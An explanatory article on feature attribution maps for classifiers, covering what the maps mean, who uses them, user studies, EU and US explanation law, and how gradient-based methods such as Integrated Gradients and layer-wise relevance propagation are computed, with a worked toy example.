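# Feature attribution maps: showing experts which inputs mattered to a classifier, and where the maps mislead

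## What an attribution map is

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray, an email or a row of a table, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for the X-ray. Developers mostly no longer write the classification rule themselves. They give a learning algorithm many examples whose classes they know, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs fit the examples. The finished function, called the model, can then classify new inputs. A large model contains millions of these numbers, and a radiologist can't tell from reading them why the model classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia. Feature attribution methods give a partial explanation by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to that one output. People usually view these numbers as a picture.

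A classifier normally computes a number for each class, called the class score, and chooses the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax, which divides exp(S) for a class with score S by the sum of the same expression over all classes. This conversion affects explanations because a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the unconverted scores when they synthesised images typical of a class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explained probabilities. The term "class score" covers both unconverted scores and probabilities.

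A feature is one unit of the input: a pixel, a region of an image, a word, a column in a table. What counts as a unit is partly up to whoever makes the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the units a person can read are often not the ones the model receives. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that encode each word, while the explanation simply lists words as present or absent. (Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use "feature" for patterns of internal activity, which is a different thing.)

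An attribution score is the number a method gives one feature for one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution, for a classifier F and an input x with n features, as a list of n numbers. The i-th number is the contribution of feature i to F(x), relative to a reference input called the baseline. A positive score usually marks evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it, though some methods keep only the size. An attribution map shows the scores for one input as a picture, such as a heat map for an image, coloured words for a text or a bar chart for a table. "Saliency map" is the older name for the image version.

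### An image, a text and a table

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that damages the eye, and a neural network can grade its severity from a photograph of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues computed a score for every pixel of one such photograph and laid the scores over a grey copy of it, with positive scores in green and negative scores in red. The coloured pixels were concentrated in a few small spots that appear to be lesions. The rim of each lesion was green and the interior was red, so they concluded that the network relies on the lesion's boundary, which is a reasonable guess but can't be established from a single image.

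One example is a text classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. For a question that begins "how many townships", it predicts a number, and the words "how many" get high attribution scores, as expected. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", it correctly predicts a yes/no answer, but the name "charles" is one of the words that raised the score for that answer type.

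For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient record with one column per symptom. The map is a short bar chart, with bars for sneezing and headache on the flu side and a bar for "no fatigue" on the other side.

Each map is for one class and one input, so readers need to know the class to interpret the map. Ribeiro's group gave an image classifier a photograph for which its top three classes were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). They made a map for each class, and each map highlighted different regions. The "electric guitar" map included the fretboard, which partly explains why the classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

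### One prediction of one finished model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model over all its inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a neural network that predicts which critical care patients will die. A global method gives age one importance value for the whole model, and a local method gives age a separate value for each patient.

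Local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to distinguish the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by the length and width of its petals and sepals. The local explanation for *Iris setosa* was that the petals were too small to be *versicolor*, and for *Iris virginica* that they were too large. Averaging signed scores over all the flowers could cancel out much of these opposite effects of petal size, and the group gave this kind of cancellation as one reason to explain single cases. The images that Simonyan and colleagues synthesised are global explanations, since each shows what raises the score of a class and does not correspond to any actual photograph.

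Attribution explains an existing model, an approach called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. They turned to attribution because the most accurate models on large datasets are often too complex for people to understand directly.

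More transparent designs can be less accurate, by an amount that varies. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report one example in *Grad-CAM*. An earlier technique for drawing heat maps required developers to replace part of an image network and retrain it. The altered network put the wrong class first on 33.4% of validation images, compared with 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged. Models with a simple form can also be hard to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a plain weighted sum becomes unreadable once hundreds of features contribute to it.

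### Four meanings of "mattered"

Any of these pictures can lead a reader to say "this feature mattered". People use that sentence in at least four senses, and a feature can matter in one sense but not in another.

Saying that a feature mattered may mean that a small change to it would move the class score. The derivative of the score with respect to the feature measures this. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need the least change to affect the score the most. Baehrens and colleagues read the sign as the direction in which the prediction would move if the feature increased slightly. The derivative describes the model's behavior only near one input. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains that if a model ignores a feature everywhere, the derivative is zero everywhere, but a derivative of zero at one input doesn't show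 that the model ignores the feature.

Saying that a feature mattered may also mean that the score would have been different without it. Most models can't accept an input with a missing feature, so testing this requires simulating the feature's absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) found 26 existing methods that do this. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature.

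A feature's measured importance also depends a good deal on whether one removes it from the finished model or trains a new model without it. Raskutti and colleagues give an example of a model that averages two features whose values are always equal. These could be two columns of a hospital table that record the same blood test. Changing one column changes the finished model's output, but a new model trained without that column predicts just as well as the old one, because the other column contains the same information.

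A feature can also matter by accounting for a share of the difference between the class score for the actual input and the score for a baseline input. A method that divides this difference among the features has the property called completeness if the attribution scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), where x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the need for a baseline by analogy with ordinary blame, where people compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for pictures. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction, so their scores account for the difference between that average and the prediction for this input.

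Completeness lets attributions be read as shares of a prediction's score, which derivatives alone do not allow. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan's group reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction's score and all other pairs −3%. But completeness does not determine how the score should be divided among the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a deliberately bad rule that counts every pixel of a positively classified image as evidence for the class, even though the scores still add up to the classifier's output.

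The remaining meaning concerns the world that the data came from. A doctor who hears that a feature is important is likely to think that it tells one something about the disease, in other words that it carries information about the true class. Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, build on the argument that people often make this assumption without noticing it. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

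The assumption can be false even when the map is right about the model. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. In their smallest example, Y is the true class, X₂ is noise unrelated to Y, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear classifier adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. Because it gives them equal weight, changing X₂ alone moves the score as much as changing X₁ by the same amount, although X₂ on its own is useless for predicting Y.

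Even "carries information" can mean two things, depending on whether one considers the feature alone or together with the others. In another of Raskutti's examples, each of two features is a coin flip, and the true class is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about the class, but the two together determine it. None of the four meanings is a claim about causes. A symptom may be excellent evidence of a disease, and may change a classifier's score a lot, even if treating the symptom does nothing for the disease.

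No single method captures all of this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a heat map is meaningful only together with the choices behind it. The examples of the suppressor and the duplicated blood test strongly support this conclusion.

### A short history

Baehrens and colleagues proposed derivatives as explanations of single decisions in 2009, when, by their account, decision trees were the only classifiers that came with individual explanations. Interest in maps for images grew quickly from 2013, after neural networks had become much better than other methods at recognising objects in photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image to find out which ones the classification depended on. A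 month later Simonyan and colleagues published the gradient saliency map, which needs a single backward pass through the network. They trained their network on 1.2 million images whose labels named their contents but not where anything was, yet the maps showed roughly where the object was. In 2015 Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a signed share.

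The methods most people now encounter first were published in 2016 and 2017. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small, readable model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, so it works for any classifier. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map covers whichever animal's class is chosen. Integrated Gradients, the method behind the retina picture, adds up derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, also showed that six existing methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, produce explanations of the same additive form. Many variants have followed, but the 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still organises the subject around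 these families.

### A toy classifier

Real classifiers are too big for anyone to check an explanation by hand, so a very small one is useful. Take an X-ray with two regions, A and B, which supply evidence of pneumonia of strength a and b. The class score for pneumonia is

min(1, a + b),

that is, add up the evidence and stop at 1. The case to explain has a = 1 and b = 0.6. The sum is 1.6, so the score is 1.

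The formula has a cap because the output of a real network can also flatten out once the evidence is strong. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature function of the same shape for this reason; it climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. In this case region A reaches the cap alone, so region B's evidence doesn't raise the output, though the same evidence would have counted in a patient whose region A was clear. Even when the whole formula is known, the answer to "how much did region B matter?" depends on what one means by "matter". The formula doesn't show whether either region carries information about pneumonia, and finding out would take X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is known.

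## Deciding who the explanation is for

The useful meaning of "mattered" depends on what the reader of an attribution map wants to find out. Suppose a bank's classifier predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and a bar chart shows the attribution scores for one rejected application. At least four kinds of people could have a reason to look at the chart.

A developer wants to know whether the model is broken. Attribution scores are well suited to this because a developer can spot a long bar for an input that should not matter, such as the application's serial number, and then test the suspicion on other applications. A sensible-looking chart is much weaker evidence that the model works, since a fault may appear only for other applicants.

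A domain expert, in this case the loan officer, wants to know whether to accept the output. A list of weighted features shows what the score depended on, but the officer still has to judge whether those are good grounds for refusing this applicant. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram after the radiologist has found it. The map may accurately show what the model relied on without helping the radiologist make the diagnosis or choose the next step.

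An auditor wants to know whether the model uses something it must not use, such as the applicant's sex. If sex is a column in the table, and the method gives scores only to features the model uses (not all methods do), then a nonzero score shows that the model used sex for that application. A zero score doesn't rule out that the model uses sex for other applicants. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also warn that an explanation can point to an acceptable-looking feature, such as a postcode, that serves as a proxy for a legally protected one. To recognize that proxy, the auditor needs to know who lives where, which isn't in the chart.

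The applicant, or affected person, wants to know "why me?" and "what can I change?". People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of a Mr. Jones who opened the window "because he was hot", which is a useless answer for someone asking why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Attribution scores that use a baseline are also comparisons. They can show why an applicant scored lower than the average applicant, but the applicant may want to know why a neighbour got the loan and they didn't.

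Attribution scores don't tell the applicant what to change. A counterfactual explanation does this better because it describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as an income $5,000 higher. What it should include still depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that age is no use in advice on getting the loan next time, because applicants can't become younger. For an applicant who wants to contest the refusal as age discrimination, age may be the most important factor to include.

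### Who uses the maps

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and most explanations went to engineers who were checking a model before release. The paper lists eight selected uses, five for engineers and one each for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None of these uses involved showing an explanation to the person affected by the decision.

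One of the companies analysed video of drivers' faces, and its experience shows why engineers found the maps so useful. Its smile detector relied on the mouth, as the engineers expected. But a second detector, meant to recognise raised cheeks, also relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer who sees this knows there is a problem and has some idea how to fix it, while a driver could do nothing with the same map. Even the engineers could only use the maps one video at a time, and found no meaningful way to combine them across 100 million frames.

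The organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. Many organisations had no framework for deciding what they wanted an explanation for. They also tended to treat domain experts' judgment as the standard for a correct explanation, and the computed explanations often didn't match it. One company that explains credit models found LIME's explanations unexpected and at odds with human intuition. LIME does have a weakness, since its results vary with the random samples it draws. But intuition is a risky test, because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals a fault in the model. Comparing an explanation with intuition tests its plausibility (whether the map matches what a person would expect to see), not its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model computes).

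Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in the field, so they were probably more careful than average. The interviews are also seven years old. Moshkovitz's group later surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The sample is so small that each person accounts for about three percentage points.

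Feature attribution was still the most widely used approach, chosen by 70.6% of respondents, but they spread their choices over 16 techniques. They mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. For faithfulness, 23.5% had either assumed it or not evaluated it. Even so, about three quarters said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. People who like these tools may have been more willing to answer, as the survey paper acknowledges. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

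The respondents' goals are the most worrying part. Of the respondents, 58.8% named "understanding patterns in data", the same share named "enhancing trust", and 52.9% named debugging. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. People who use a map to understand data are trying to learn about the world, and a suppressor can mislead them. Enhancing trust is an odd goal. Freiesleben and König argue that an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and that a method designed to produce trust will produce it for bad models too.

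### Do researchers build explanations for themselves?

Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that most researchers in the field were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They borrowed the idea from Alan Cooper, a software designer who blamed bad software on programmers designing for people like themselves. By this argument, the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would explain it to others.

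Their evidence was a quick scan of a reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 on-topic papers, four cited relevant social science on how people explain things, and one more built its method on such research. Evaluation with data on human behaviour was applicable to 14 papers, and four included it. They called the scan merely illustrative, and it is too small to support a stronger claim.

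Suh, Hurley and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. After reading those, they counted 128 that had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the total. That figure is almost certainly far too low. The search terms covered experiments, tests, trials and interviews but not the common phrase "user study", so a paper that used only that phrase would have been missed. Moshkovitz's group had a language model read 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and it found user studies in 11%. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which Suh's group cites, put the share at one in five. The true share is probably closer to these figures, which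 are still low for a field that is supposed to help people understand something.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare attribution methods to approximate models in science, such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very high precision on very large or very small scales. The reader's knowledge matters because an engineer who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but someone who takes it for the whole truth can't. They also adapt an example about insects and spiders to show what a single weight per feature leaves out. A creature with six legs and four wings is probably a bee. With three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but with two, it may be a fly. A spider would have eight legs and no wings. A fixed weight for "number of wings" can't capture this, because the effect of a change depends on its size and on the number of legs.

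One reply is that a specialist's tool doesn't have to serve everyone, just as an electrocardiogram is useful even if the patient can't read it. Mittelstadt's group largely accepts this, and calls such approximations extremely useful for experts who know when they fail. Miller's group doesn't want human experiments in every paper. Freiesleben and König add that what should count as an explanation is a conceptual question that experiments can't settle, and that no single technique is best for all purposes.

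The reply works for a tool offered only to specialists who understand its limits. Attribution methods often don't meet that condition. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME with the example of a doctor reading a flu prediction, although they did test the method on people. It is also doubtful that specialists understand the limits, since 15 of 34 experienced users didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Experiments on how data scientists read attribution plots raise the same doubt.

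Moshkovitz's group therefore wants papers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. Its count of recent papers suggests the field is far from this, since 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it, but the group argues that researchers there could see predictions getting more accurate, while explanation research has no comparable measure of success. This seems right, and it makes choosing an audience necessary, because without an audience and a task there is nothing to measure.

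### Experiments with non-experts

A team in Linz, Austria, chose to study mushroom picking because most people can relate to it and a mistake can be fatal. In a fictitious phone app, a real image classifier named the species in a photograph, and participants decided whether they would pick the mushroom. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account, describes three rounds. In an online study with 410 people, those who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions, while a short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The benefit appeared again among 328 visitors to an arts festival, who hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest.

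In those two rounds, the app showed both a Grad-CAM heat map and the photograph's nearest neighbours (the known examples that the classifier treats as most similar to it). Festival visitors told the team that they had mostly looked at the neighbours. So Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested the two separately in an experiment with 501 people, and added a third technique that linked heat maps to named mushroom parts and properties. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most, and the team concluded that Grad-CAM may be less useful to end users than people had expected. This is probably because the neighbours let a person compare mushrooms, whereas a heat map only shows where the classifier found its evidence. In general, explanations seemed to help most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one. The result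 comes from one classifier and hand-picked photographs, so it doesn't show that heat maps are useless to everyone.

Another possibility is that any chart looks helpful. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested this with a placebo, as in a medical trial, in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They recruited 796 novices online and showed them bar charts for pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. (These models predict a number rather than a class, but the charts are of the same kind.) The novices had to choose the model that would be more accurate in use. One model had been trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

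Some participants saw SHAP scores, others saw the weights of ridge or lasso models (two simple kinds of weighted sum), and the placebo group saw random numbers. The percentages of correct choices were as follows.

| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features, many of them often empty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
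| Random (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |

On the larger set of features, people shown random bars answered correctly 60% of the time. Dinu's group suspects that they ignored the bars and chose the model with the lower error on the screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on that. This shortcut gives the right answer in six out of ten cases with the larger set and five out of ten with the smaller. Without a placebo group, a researcher could have credited the SHAP charts with the whole 69.5%, when their advantage over random bars was about nine points on the larger set and only three on the smaller. People shown ridge weights did worse than the placebo group on the larger set, so an explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. The experiment was narrow, though, because choosing between two models is closer to a developer's job than to an applicant's.

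In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like drawings of an object's edges. They tested computing graduates, about half of whom had never used saliency maps, so the results apply to technically educated beginners rather than the general public. For each of 12 classes of photograph, participants looked at three images with maps and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, about 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Participants also predicted whether the classifier would get further photographs right, and were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME.

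These differences are small, and since every group had maps, the study can't show whether any of the three methods was better than no map. Participants reported about the same trust and satisfaction with all three, so ratings alone would have missed Grad-CAM's advantage. Suh's group found that many of the human evaluations it read consisted of little more than asking people whether they thought something was explainable, or which of two explanations was more so when one was obviously bad. The Kares result is a good reason to put little weight on such answers.

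### What the law requires

The organisations in Bhatt's interviews served affected people least of all their audiences, and this is the audience the law gives rights to. In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because CK had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, despite having a good credit score.

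According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a court can examine trade secrets in private (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*). In the judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bare attribution list would probably not be enough, because it could help someone like CK notice a wrong entry in the data but not work out what data would have led to a contract.

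Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes. An attribution list could supply some of the "main elements", but it wouldn't satisfy Article 86 alone because it can't describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the output or could overrule it.

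It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment in mid-2026 postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the amendment postpones only certain duties and categories of system. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* described the proposed delay as applying to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But a company could object that the right only covers high-risk systems and that the rules defining that category have yet to take effect, so December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

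An attribution list fits American law most closely. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also lets the lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, so the notice need not tell applicants what to change.

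A lender could therefore take the few features that lowered the score most, put them into plain words and send them to the applicant. Under the commentary, the lender may choose these features by comparing the applicant's points on each one with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed, which amounts to choosing a baseline. An applicant whose income is low for the whole pool but typical of people who narrowly passed could get "income" as a reason under the first method but not the second. Under either method, the reasons have to be the real ones, so a lender that sends out an unfaithful attribution list risks breaking the law as well as misleading the applicant.

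## Computing attributions from gradients

A developer who has the model itself, and not just its outputs, can compute attribution scores from the calculation that produced the class score. Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A forward pass computes the class score from the input, layer by layer. A backward pass starts at the class score and uses the chain rule to find how sensitive the score is to each earlier number. Training a network takes a huge number of backward passes, so the software for them is fast.

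### The plain gradient

The simplest method takes the derivative of the class score S with respect to each feature and uses it as the attribution score:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. One backward pass computes every derivative, even for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, so no other method here needs less computation.

The toy X-ray classifier shows the main fault of using gradients as attributions. Its pneumonia score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the evidence from two regions of the image. When a + b is below 1, a small increase in either value raises the score by the same amount, so both derivatives are 1. In the case to explain, a = 1 and b = 0.6, so the sum is 1.6 and a small change to either value leaves the score at 1. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and someone who read it as a list of the evidence would conclude that neither region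 contributed to the diagnosis.

This is called saturation, when the score no longer responds to features that produced it. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, but it doesn't show which features produced the score. Probabilities saturate easily because the softmax flattens out as the classifier becomes confident. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own unconverted score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Using the unconverted score avoids the flattening from the softmax, but not saturation inside the network.

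Gradient maps of photographs also look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over areas where a person sees nothing of interest. To find out why, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, gradually moved a photograph towards a copy with imperceptible noise and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives swung sharply. If that is typical, much of the grain in a map depends on differences in pixel values too small to see. The group also acknowledged that the scattered pixels may really matter to the network, in which case the grainy map is accurate.

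### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that maps changed little beyond 50 copies, which require 50 backward passes. They chose these settings by eye, and the best σ varied from image to image. They also inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, but a method that removed real but scattered evidence would also produce maps that look coherent.

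Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average is exactly the gradient of a different model, whose score is the average of the original model's scores over noisy copies of the input. So a SmoothGrad map accurately describes a smoothed version of the classifier. This holds only if the average keeps the gradients' signs. Dropping the signs before averaging often gives clearer maps for photographs, but the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

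Adding noise doesn't help much with saturation either. In the toy case with σ = 0.2, only about 1.7% of noisy copies fall below the cap, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.017, 0.017). The scores are equal even though region A supplied more evidence than region B, because a derivative measures the effect of one more unit of evidence, not how many units are there.

### Multiplying by the input

An obvious fix is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value, which still takes one backward pass. This is exact for a model that is just a weighted sum, since a feature with value x and weight w adds xw to the total. For other models it is an approximation, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it has an unstated baseline of zero.

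Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, because when the gradient is zero, inputs of 1 and 0.6 both still get a score of zero. Gradient times input can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of one neuron that outputs max(0, x − 10). When x is 9.99, the output and the attribution are both zero. When x is 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the derivative is now 1, so the feature gets a score of 10.01. The bias gets an offsetting score of −10, which a map of the features doesn't show.

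Smilkov's group noticed two further problems when the input is an image. If the software encodes black as zero, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Multiplying by the image also copies the image's own edges into the map, so the map can look sharp even if the gradient has no edges.

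### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by looking at the whole route by which the score reached its final value. One starts at the baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and adds up the gradients on the way. The attribution score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

where the derivative is the one at the point x′ + α(x − x′), and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average derivative along the path, and the bracket in front is the distance the feature travelled.

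For the toy classifier with baseline (0, 0), the evidence in the two regions at fraction α of the path is α and 0.6α, which adds up to 1.6α. This total reaches the cap of 1 when α = 1/1.6 = 0.625. Both derivatives are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so both integrals are 0.625. Multiplying by each region's distance from the baseline gives 1 × 0.625 = 0.625 for region A and 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 for region B. Unlike the earlier methods, this one gives both regions substantial credit, in proportion to their evidence.

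The two scores add up to 1, so they satisfy completeness, and Integrated Gradients does so for any differentiable model. Let g(α) be the class score at fraction α of the path. A small step along the path changes feature i at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and the right side into the sum of the attribution scores. The sharp corner in a ReLU normally makes no difference, because the path crosses such corners only at isolated points.

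A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. In the toy case with 20 points, 12 lie below the cap, so the scores come out as 0.6 and 0.36 and their total is 4% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output curved so much. They recommend checking the total, which is easy and catches numerical mistakes, and adding points if it is off.

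How the total is divided among the features depends on the path. A path that raises region A's evidence to 1 before changing region B's would give (1, 0), which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles. That is a good reason to prefer it when choosing a single path. Averaging over several paths can satisfy the same condition, and this leads to the Shapley value.

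A straight path also has the practical weakness of passing through inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. The path from a black baseline to a photograph passes through very dim versions of the photograph, and the path from an all-zero baseline to a sentence passes through lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words. Sarpong and Commey note that nothing in the training data constrains the classifier's gradients at such inputs, but the attribution scores still include those gradients. Changing the baseline changes both the path and the quantity to be divided, so it can alter the map considerably.

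### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, reaches a complete division in one backward pass. Bach and colleagues treat the class score as a quantity called relevance, all of which starts at the output neuron. Each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, and the total should stay the same from layer to layer. Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it. If neuron i has output xᵢ and the connection to neuron j has weight wᵢⱼ, then i contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and it receives

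Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the total that went into neuron j, including the bias. If the toy classifier is a single neuron that adds a and b and caps the result, region A gets 1/1.6 = 0.625 and region B gets 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

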